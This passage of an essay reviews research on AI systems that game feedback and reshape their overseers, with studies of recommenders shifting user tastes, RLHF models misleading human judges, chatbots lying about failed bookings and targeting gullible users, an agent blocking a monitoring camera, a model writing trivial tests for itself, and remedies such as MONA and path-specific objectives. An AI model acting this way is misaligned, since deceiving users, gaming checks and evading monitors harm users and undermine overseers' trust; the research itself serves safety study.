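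The reward function gave one point per click throughout, and nothing interfered with it. The readers are part of the environment, so Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the problem as tampering with how the environment develops. They conclude that most remedies for reward tampering do not apply. Several of those remedies assume that the person's real wishes do not affect what the agent observes next, but a recommender has to learn from clicks, which depend on those wishes.

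### Making people easier to predict

Russell's claim was specifically about predictability. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulation in which predictable users are worth more to the recommender.

In the simulation, each user's taste is a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. The closer the two directions are, the higher the engagement. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees and pick from a list of items at each step. Their picks are partly random, but less so when their tastes are near 80 degrees, and much less so near 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement from users with tastes in those regions. Users' tastes also change. Following an economic theory of chosen preferences, users drift toward tastes they expect the recommender to serve well, while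 giving some weight to their current tastes.

Carroll and colleagues trained a myopic recommender, which counts only the engagement from the next choice, and a long-horizon one. They then scored the content each user picked against three sets of tastes: the user's tastes at the time, the user's original tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed under random recommendations.

| Engagement judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
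|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Tastes after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving nearly everyone's tastes into one small region. Judged by their original tastes, the content had slightly negative value. The theory of changeable judges predicts this pattern. The myopic recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but less strongly.

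The last column shows a mitigation that worked. Carroll and colleagues added the second and third measures to the training objective, with the same weight as engagement, and the recommender stopped herding users. Engagement was about 30% lower than with the unpenalized long-horizon recommender. They describe this loss as slight, but a company whose revenue depends on engagement might disagree. Because a real company cannot observe users' true tastes, they also repeated the training with a model of users inferred only from past choices, and the penalty worked almost as well.

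Carroll and colleagues say they set up their experiment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that this need not hold in real settings. In both simulations, ordinary training led the system to act on an incentive built into the setup, but neither simulation can show that real people's tastes change as the simulated ones do.

A system can also change who judges it without changing anyone's mind. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues studied the same kind of hidden incentive with a simpler training method. A recommender can exploit this incentive by attracting more users who are easy to please. If a company averages ratings over its current users, the average will rise when demanding users leave.

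### Experiments on real feeds

The field evidence on people is mixed and bears on premise 4 only indirectly. Around the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months. Those users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to reorder people's X feeds for ten days. People who saw fewer posts hostile to the other party came to feel slightly warmer toward it, and people who saw more came to feel slightly colder.

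The first result is evidence against large effects from commercial ranking, but it measured the effect of removing an algorithm after years of use. If the algorithm had already changed people, three months without it might not change them back. The second result suggests that the order of a feed can move attitudes. Neither experiment tested whether a platform earned more from people whose attitudes had moved, which Russell's argument depends on. Outside simulations, I know of no demonstration that a recommender learned to change people because changing them was profitable.

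### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

Language models have a more direct route to reward, because a person, or a model of a person, grades what they write. Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) whether standard training makes a model better at its task or only better at convincing people.

They used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a puzzle. They used RLHF to train small open models with about seven billion parameters. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest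 tests, because they had noticed in a pilot study that people check code with a couple of simple tests.

They then paid 45 people to judge the outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program. The judges earned more for correct decisions. They did not know which version of the model had produced an output, and nobody saw the same question twice.

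| | Judges' error rate, before → after RLHF | Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges' approval rose by between 6 and 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so the judges relied on their own tests, which the code passed. One such program passed 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's attempt at the same problem, but the judge accepted only the trained model's program. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the untrained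 model's, so they had not become lazier.

All of this exploits people's judgment. The judges' belief about one answer changed, but they still judged answers by whether they were right, and the next question started afresh. The models had practiced on automatic stand-ins rather than on these people, and they learned to use weaknesses that real judges turned out to share. A manager with ten minutes to check the research assistant's report would be in much the same position, and would probably still care about sources afterward.

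### What held up

Wen and colleagues presented their setup as ordinary practice. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026).

The stories in the reading task average about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training code cut them off after fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward models saw only the question, the two answers and the argument, not the story. A model in this position can't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model can't tell whether its answers are correct, so training can only make it sound more correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the trained model chose the same answer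 letter about 98% of the time.

They then repeated one of the three experiments, the reading task with the general reward model, using a newer model, full stories and step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and reward no longer rose without a gain in accuracy. When they cut the stories again but kept the other improvements, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the model still did not gain reward at the expense of accuracy. The original result therefore depended on more than the missing text.

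Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, and they did not rerun the reading task with the other reward model or the programming task at all. They note that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, and that a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the programming result. Wen's team replied in a version of the critique posted online, *do language models really learn to mislead humans via rlhf*. They argue that cutting off text is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the stories from the reward model on purpose, because real raters don't have time to check long documents either.

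It seems fair to conclude that the reading experiment shows what RLHF does when the model cannot do the task and the judge cannot check it, rather than what ordinary RLHF does. This narrower finding is what the payoff condition predicts for work that an agent can't do well. Once honest work could raise accuracy to 72%, training led the model to do that work. Developers can fix a truncated story more easily than a task that is too hard for both the model and its overseers. The programming result, which is the least damaged of the three, is closer to the second case.

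Another experiment suggests that training also changes how much harm different kinds of misleading language do. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied people making purchasing decisions with an AI assistant's help. Before RLHF, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading someone with true statements) led to poor decisions about equally often. After RLHF, paltering did more harm and vague wording did less. A rule that forbids only false statements would not prohibit paltering. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating an answer's consequences before collecting the rating, so that a person who was misled can rate the answer lower.

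### Finding the gullible two percent

A model doesn't know its paid raters, so it can learn only tricks that work on people in general, but it may know a lot about its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on the kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chatbot companies collect from users.

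A second language model simulated each user and rated the chatbot's replies from one to ten. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and ran the experiment in four settings.

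In the therapy setting, users wanted encouragement for a bad habit and rewarded the chatbot for giving it, so it learned to do so. It praised a pharmacist with a gambling problem for planning to take medication from work and sell it. In the political setting, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed. In the booking setting, the tool for buying tickets always failed, but users could not see this, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. All three behaviors exploit users' existing wish for approval or their inability to see what happened, without changing the users themselves.

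The fourth setting comes closer to changing the judge. A user was unsure about trying something risky, such as relaxing with online bingo. If the user went ahead, the simulation gave them a good experience, and they tended to rate the chatbot's next reply more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Its first reply earned extra reward through its effect on the user's later state, just as the research assistant's first report affects the second grade through the manager's opinion. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the good experience was unrealistic, and nobody's values had to change. They call their results *feedback gaming* and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes.

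Their most worrying result comes from the therapy setting, where they made most users independent-minded and gave the rest a trait suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Only this second group rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when the group was 2% of the population, the model learned to identify its members and encourage their bad habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

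A model can gain from harming gullible users even when they are rare, as long as it can recognize them. Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and encouraging a bad habit gains the model one point with them and loses it one point with anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, encouragement loses it 0.96 points per conversation on average. If it can, it encourages only the gullible users and gains 0.02 points on average. The sign that identifies them need not be obvious. In one version of the experiment, users differed only in their favorite color, and the model learned that people who liked red would reward bad advice. In another, the opening messages were identical, so the model had to work out who was gullible over two turns, and it made mistakes. When half the users were gullible, it gave harmful replies to 75% of them and 20% of the others.

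Standard tests missed this. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model scored the same as the original model on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. The developer can check conversations from training, but an outside evaluator who doesn't know which users to imitate would probably see a well-behaved chatbot.

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into training, up to three-quarters of the total. This improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. They also had another model discard harmful conversations before training on the rest, which often helped. In the booking setting, this filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. It learned this second way of getting good ratings by trial and error,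 with no sign of planning.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model nearly always defended the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had written. The researchers did not train on this reasoning, so the training on replies had changed it. They caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at the answer. Even so, a sincere-sounding justification gives little help to an overseer who hopes to catch manipulation by reading the reasoning.

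Language models played all the users in these experiments, so the results may not carry over to real people. Williams and colleagues respond that their argument requires only a few real people to give similar feedback. That seems plausible for flattery and hidden errors, but it is harder to say how often a real chatbot would meet the conditions of the fourth setting. Harmful behavior also increased with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large as the model in the main experiments.

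### Nothing to gain from later opinions

The language models in these studies mostly could not gain from a lasting change in anyone's judgment. Wen and colleagues rewarded each output on its own. Two of Williams and colleagues' four settings ended after one reply, and the others ended after two. An assistant that writes one report for each manager can gain from flattering the manager in that report, but not from persuading the manager to stop caring about sources, because the manager's later grades will go to someone else. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about premise 4 when the benefit of changing someone's judgment takes weeks to arrive.

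Williams and colleagues tried longer horizons, of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for long conversations improve. That expectation is reasonable but has not been demonstrated. For now, the evidence that a long horizon makes a difference comes mainly from simulated recommenders, in which a few dozen steps were enough for the gains from changing users to outweigh the reward lost in changing them.

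Retraining a chatbot on fresh ratings does not obviously reward it for influencing later ratings. Suppose the chatbot persuades a user in March to prefer confident answers, and in April the user gives confident answers more thumbs-ups. The April training reinforces the April answers, but not the March conversation that changed the user's mind, unless the developer scores the whole history together. The chatbot may still drift along with its users, and the drift may be bad for them, but it would be a side effect of the training, as it was for the assistant whose short reports gradually wore out its manager's patience.

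A developer that trains on whole relationships with users, or on whether people come back next month, would remove this protection. Recommender developers have gone further in this direction. Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that the industry was increasingly optimizing for long-term engagement, and Kasirzadeh and Evans cite Facebook's work on such recommenders.

### Flattery in deployed chatbots

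The best-known incident in a deployed product occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users then had. The update had made the model so flattering that it was unreliable, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, which had weakened the main signal keeping flattery in check. Its usual tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off.

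OpenAI's update resembled what Williams and colleagues had simulated a few months before, including the reassuring test results. Even Chandna and colleagues, who doubt the evidence about paid raters, accept that training on user feedback has led production systems to mislead people. The update exploited a taste for praise that users already had, but its flattery was excessive. OpenAI reversed it within days because so many people complained, so a model that flattered only the few users who would never complain would have lasted longer.

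Sycophancy predates that update. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* summarizes work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found it in RLHF-trained models generally and traced it partly to the training data. In one widely used dataset, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs.

Controlled studies are better evidence than incidents of whether flattery changes people. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reviews several. In one, by Myra Cheng and colleagues, AI systems agreed with users far more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. After a sycophantic answer about a personal conflict, people were less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality.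 Another found that sycophantic AI can lead people to overestimate their own abilities.

These are changes in what people believe about themselves and what they intend to do, so they go beyond exploitation. They would count as overseer-shaping if they also changed how people rated later answers. A user who has come to expect agreement may well give the first honest reply a lower rating. But the experiments measured ratings of the flattering answers, not later ones, so this effect is still a guess.

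People also notice flattery and push back. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, from the second half of 2025. Users tested the chatbot with deliberately bad business ideas, pretended to be somebody else, reworded a question to see whether the answer flipped, or gave the same request to a rival product. Some wrote instructions to make it more critical. This gives some support to Hayek's view that competition protects people, because they can use a second source to find faults in the first. But users who post on such a forum are probably more alert than most. Others, often isolated or dealing with trauma, wanted the affirmation and found it helpful. The researchers estimated that about 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern about sycophancy and that 1.4% concerned something like addiction, but these figures are rough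 because they come from keyword counts.

A 2026 Anthropic analysis of real conversations with its Claude models looked for more serious cases, in which an exchange could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For example, the assistant might confirm a user's belief that others were persecuting them, or write personal messages that the user then sent unchanged. Severe cases were rare, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. Training on those ratings without a correction would therefore reinforce such conversations. The analysis covered only the conversations, not what happened to the users afterward. People who want to hear that they are right may also seek out such conversations, in which case their high ratings would reflect judgments they already held.

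## Myopic and approval-directed training

The chatbots that learned to flatter their raters could not benefit from changing anyone's mind in a lasting way, because their training scored only a reply or two at a time. Some researchers want to impose this limit deliberately through *myopic training*, which credits an action only for its own immediate reward. An assistant trained this way gains nothing if a persuasive first report raises the grades its manager gives in later weeks, so premise 4 does not hold.

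Myopia alone would also make the assistant much less useful. Suppose it could spend a week building a database of reliable sources, which would get a 4 that week and improve every later report. A myopic assistant would instead write another ordinary report, which would get an 8. Most versions of the defense therefore rely on the overseer to consider long-term effects.

### Rating one action at a time

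Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed an early version in 2014. An *approval-directed agent* chooses each action separately, taking the one its overseer would rate highest. In Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, an agent called Arthur does this by predicting how its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action. If Arthur carries out a plan that lasts for months, it is because Hugh rates each step highly.

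In another essay on Arbital, Christiano calls such agents "act-based" because they act on the user's preferences about what to do next. He argues that this makes them robust to certain errors. An agent with only a vague understanding of people could guess that its user would not approve of being killed, whereas an agent pursuing a slightly wrong long-term goal might find a reason to kill the user.

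Christiano argues that Arthur, an agent that depends on Hugh's ratings, could still outperform Hugh. Arthur could make billions of small decisions each second, and Hugh could think about each in depth because most of the ratings are hypothetical. Arthur only has to predict how Hugh would rate a decision if Hugh had powerful computers, many assistants and plenty of time. An approval-directed agent could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor, or even act as its overseer. This would give the first agent influence over the standard its successor has to meet, so the approach relies on the first agent having no reason to misuse that influence.

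Developers can rate steps without building anything like Arthur. *Process feedback* rates each step of a piece of work, while *outcome feedback* rates only the result. Uesato and colleagues argue that because people have to understand a step to rate it, process feedback may help them notice a system that gets good results by subtly manipulating people.

"Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback" compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school math problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. Without a reward model, 23.5% of final answers were wrong after outcome feedback and 22.3% after process feedback. The reasoning differed more. Among problems with correct final answers, the best model trained directly on final answers made a reasoning mistake in 12.4% of cases, compared with 3.8% for the best model trained step by step. These figures are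 rough, since the 12.4% could be anything from 2% to 23%, depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake. A reward model trained only on final answers agreed better with people's ratings of the steps than with the final answers themselves, and training against it reduced reasoning mistakes to 5.5%.

A model solving math problems has nobody to manipulate, so the study shows only that good results can hide bad steps. Rating each step also doesn't make training myopic. The research assistant's manager already rates every report, and a persuasive first report still increases the total reward if training adds up the grades. A designer has to decide both what the overseer rates and how far back training credits earlier actions for the resulting reward.

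### The overseer's forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, treat these as separate choices. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In situation $s$, the agent learns to take the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no $r^A$. It adds up the rewards that the agent actually goes on to receive.

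Suppose the manager adds up to ten points for how useful a week's work will be later. The source database gets a 4 for the week and a 6 for its future use, for a total of 10, which is more than the 8 for an ordinary report. The essay against source-checking gets a 6 for the week and nothing for its future use, because a manager who still cares about sources sees no future use in it. The assistant therefore builds the database, whether or not the manager recognizes the essay as an attempt at persuasion.

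The approval must not depend on the action's later effects. If the manager waited until December and credited the first report with the grades that followed it, the persuasive essay would again be rewarded.

Farquhar and colleagues prove their main result with a causal influence diagram. Under ordinary training, a path runs from an action $a_i$ to every later reward:

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j.$$

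The agent can therefore have an instrumental control incentive on every later state. MONA removes later rewards from the utility that the action is meant to raise. The only remaining paths from the action to that utility run through the current state to $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, so the agent can have an incentive to control the current state and those two rewards, but nothing after them.

They concede that this leaves an incentive to manipulate the source of the approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The assistant's report can still affect its own grade by changing the manager's state of mind. MONA may even strengthen this incentive, because the manager now also grades a forecast, which is harder to check than a citation. If the essay on speed convinces the manager while they are reading it, they may give it high marks for its expected usefulness.

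### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In one of the experiments, a language model helped set the standard for its own work. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash received a programming problem in plain English and wrote ten tests for it. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but nobody scored how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward depended mostly on how many of its own tests the program passed.

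With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then programs that did little more than pass them. Its reward rose, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, the scores were the same, but the program's reward no longer counted as reward for writing the tests. The model earned less reward and wrote better programs. It also tried writing trivial tests, but training didn't reinforce this.

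This is close to overseer-shaping, since the model gained by making the standard easier to meet. However, the standard was a list of tests, so no person's judgment changed. To leave room for improvement, the researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, and they think this affected what it explored.

The other experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the intended result is one box. An agent that first pushes a block in front of the camera can get both boxes into the hole. Episodes last at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5 points, and an agent that maximizes reward over the whole episode always scores higher by blocking the camera.

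An agent trained with MONA pushed in one box and left the camera alone, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. The approval came from a program that already behaved as intended. With noise added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without tampering.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA without a program that gives perfect approval. In the published data for a neural-network version of the experiment, ordinary training ended with the agent blocking the camera 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval ended with the agent doing the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with classifiers trained to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior or to tampering. The best agent trained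 this way never blocked the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

Heath doesn't treat this as proof of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to tamper. The runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most used a single random seed. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring back the tampering.

### What the overseer can foresee

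An agent trained this way can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the total reward that a human expert would collect after it. At every step, the agent then chooses the action that would be best if the expert took over from there. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this agent collects at least as much reward as the expert, so it acts optimally if the expert does.

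For the same reason, MONA can discourage good actions whose value the overseer doesn't see. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that top players first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An expert who took over after that move might well have failed to take advantage of it, so approval based on the expert's play would have been low. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA will earn less reward than ordinary training almost by definition, and that it makes sense when designers don't fully trust the reward.

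Designers can recover some of that performance by making the approval better informed, but this also brings back some of the danger. Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of producing the approval by safety. In the safest, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful the action is if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent then does. If the overseer instead finishes the task in a simulator and bases the approval on the result, the agent gains from an action that leads the overseer to complete a trick unwittingly. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real outcome, and the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

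The overseer could also get the forecast from a prediction market, whose traders may foresee more than the overseer does. But traders bet on what will happen, so if they expect the essay on speed to persuade the manager, they will forecast high grades. The manager will then reward the essay without knowing why the forecast was high.

Rating with simulated hindsight, as in *RLHS*, helps reduce flattery in a single answer. But over many steps, it rewards an agent for arranging consequences that look good to the rater. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to base ratings on foresight and use other methods against flattery.

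In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. That advice is already outdated. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models do so in more sophisticated ways. However, MONA would help only with cheating that takes more than one step.

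### Influence that pays at once

Flattery usually works in only one step. The therapy chatbot, for example, got its good ratings within a reply or two, so shortening its horizon further would have changed little.

One answer is to make each step too small to do much harm. Christiano has suggested that much of an approval-directed agent's protection comes from small steps and from asking the overseer how they would rate an action if it were not taken. *Decoupled approval* builds a similar idea into the objective. Farquhar and colleagues also recommend steps smaller than the agent would need for a dangerous effect, though they add that this could severely limit a strongly superhuman system, by an unknown amount. A weekly report is a large step by this standard, since even short conversations with an AI can have lasting effects on what people believe.

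Some influence gets worse as the horizon gets shorter, as in the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues. In this example, a user who trusts a recommender rates ordinary news 10 and clickbait 12. After one piece of clickbait, the user permanently loses trust and rates news 3 and clickbait 4. A recommender that maximizes its score over one step always shows clickbait and collects 48 points over ten steps. One that plans two steps ahead compares 16 points for showing clickbait now with 22 for showing news now and clickbait next, so it shows news. If it repeats this comparison at every step, it always shows news and collects 100 points. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

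Researchers had disagreed about whether short horizons prevent influence or cause it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile them by distinguishing three effects of the horizon, any combination of which can apply to a particular kind of influence:

| Effect of a longer horizon | Does it favor influence? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can learn influence that takes many steps | Yes | Teaching someone a complex idea, or slowly changing their preferences |
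| Influence has time to repay what it cost | Yes | Converting Bob, which pays only from the third step |
| Later costs of influence start to count | No | Clickbait |

The last effect occurs only if the harm eventually lowers the reward. Clickbait backfires because users come to resent it. Alice never resents the soothing that led her to eat badly, and a manager who has stopped caring about sources won't lower any grades because of it. A longer horizon therefore discourages influence only if people come to regret it, and otherwise encourages it. This favors short horizons for limiting overseer-shaping, with a separate remedy for clickbait. Under MONA, the overseer would provide that remedy by recognizing clickbait and marking it down for the trust it will lose.

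### Selection outside the training loop

An agent trained with a one-step horizon can still learn to sacrifice immediate reward for later reward. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes an incentive that is present, because some behavior would raise performance, from one that is revealed, because the learning method tends to find that behavior. Myopic training is supposed to keep the incentive to change people from being revealed.

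They tested this with a game in which an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point now but loses a full point on the next move. An agent that counts only the current reward should therefore defect every time, and ordinary myopic learners did.

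The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, slightly changing the copies' settings. Each learner was still myopic, but many populations learned to cooperate, especially when they were large and replacements were frequent. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better when the outer loop compared them, so the loop copied them.

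Suppose a company trains twenty copies of the research assistant, each working for a different manager and rewarded only for its current report. Every twelve weeks, the company compares their latest grades and replaces the four lowest-graded assistants with duplicates of the four highest-graded. One assistant happens to write the essay on speed in its first week. By week twelve, its manager is giving it 9s while the careful assistants get 8s, so the company duplicates it. Product teams run a similar outer loop by hand when they test several versions of a chatbot for a month and keep the one users like best.

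Myopic training can fail even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning with the discount set to zero, and in three of five runs the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the agent tends to repeat its last move, it mostly sees cooperation following cooperation, with a reward of 0, and defection following defection, with a reward of −½. It can mistake this pattern for an effect of its current move.

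Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when one learner invests in a copy, the next learner there gets the benefit. In the company example, this would mean moving the assistants between managers every week. In the game, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic learners, although it still reached 20% at times with a small population and constant replacement.

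Myopic training didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. The simulation assumed that seeing an article always made users more interested in its topic, and that users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. This extra change appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly, so a weak system could pass a test that a stronger one would fail. The simulation guaranteed that users would change, but it showed that the choice of learning method affected how much they changed, even with the same measure of success.

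### No incentive, but perhaps a goal

Myopic training controls which behavior gets reinforced, but it doesn't determine all of the model's goals. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models learn to predict one word at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, so a myopically trained agent can also act on plans that extend well beyond its next reward. A model learns a great deal from human writing before anyone rates it, and developers may then try to give it a character. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 argument that such a model may pursue long-term goals its training never rewarded.

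Suppose the research assistant already has an aim of its own, such as getting companies to rely more on AI. Training gives it no incentive to change the manager's mind, but it may try anyway. Training would discourage a whole essay on the subject, which would lose it two points that week, but not one persuasive sentence in an otherwise excellent report, which would lose it none.

Shortening an agent's horizon also has no guaranteed effect on its behavior. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 points in total, and one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. A myopic agent could also take the early steps of a long trick because each one happens to look good. They think this is much less dangerous than an agent that searches for such tricks. That seems right for aims that come from training, but it has little bearing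 on a model that already had its own aims before this training.

### An imagined overseer

Designers might instead try to make the agent want its overseer's honest approval. Steven Byrnes's *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) tries to preserve the idea of approval-directed agents without relying on Iterated Distillation and Amplification (IDA), the family of methods Christiano proposed for building them. Byrnes doubts that IDA will ever produce very powerful AI.

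Byrnes starts from a comparison that Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, drew in 2018. An agent that judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing by editing that function. Similarly, an agent can judge plans by what its overseer thinks now, and an overseer who has not yet been brainwashed would rate a plan to brainwash them badly. This addresses manipulation within a single step, provided the judgment comes before the agent acts.

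A human overseer can't inspect every plan, since an agent may consider billions of them in terms that nobody else understands. The agent therefore needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, which may differ from the real one in ways that matter. Even an accurate stand-in limits what the agent can do, because it can't judge ideas that the overseer wouldn't understand. If the agent is trying to invent a new technology, that includes most of its ideas.

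Byrnes thinks human pride shows that something like this can work. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest. He would love Hugh's approval, but he wouldn't trick Hugh into thinking him honest, even if he were sure he'd get away with it. When Alex considers the trick, he immediately imagines Hugh being appalled by it, even though the real Hugh would later be impressed. Byrnes allows that Alex might do it anyway if other motives were stronger, and says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a way of building safe AI.

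The example shows that a capable mind can care about someone's approval without wanting to manipulate them, but not how reliable that motive is, since people also deceive those they admire. A commenter on the post objected that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good. Hugh might also change his mind for good reasons, which would leave Alex's imagined Hugh out of date. If Alex updates it whenever the real Hugh changes, he has to know whether he caused the change himself.

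## Objectives that disregard or forbid changes to the overseer

Myopic training protects the overseer by shortening the agent's planning horizon. Other designs let the agent plan months ahead but give it a different objective. Some score each plan as though the overseer's judgment had developed without the agent's influence. Others forbid the agent to change that judgment at all.

### Scoring a plan as if the manager had not changed

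Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, separate the agent's surroundings into ordinary parts and *delicate state*. A part is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to cause harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a designer to write a reward function that ranks them. The aim is therefore to remove the agent's reason to influence those beliefs, without deciding which are right.

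The method takes a causal influence diagram and deletes the arrows from the agent's actions to the delicate state. No path then runs from an action through the delicate state to the reward, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive there. Let $Z$ be the delicate state, $a$ the action under consideration, $\bar a$ a default action and $\pi$ the policy the agent expects to follow afterward. The *path-specific objective* is, up to a constant,

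$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the total reward that would follow if the delicate state developed as it would have after $\bar a$, while everything else responded to $a$.

Suppose the manager's opinion is delicate and the default is a careful report. Over ten weeks, the persuasive plan now earns 51 points instead of 87, because a manager who still cares about sources grades the quick reports. Careful reports earn 80. The database plan earns 85 if the database gets a 4 in the week the assistant builds it and raises each of the nine later reports from 8 to 9 by the manager's existing standards. The assistant therefore builds the database and doesn't write the essay on speed, whereas a one-step horizon would have ruled out both.

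Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. The path-specific agent evaluates its plans as though the person will stay put, so it assigns no reward to the short path and takes the long one.

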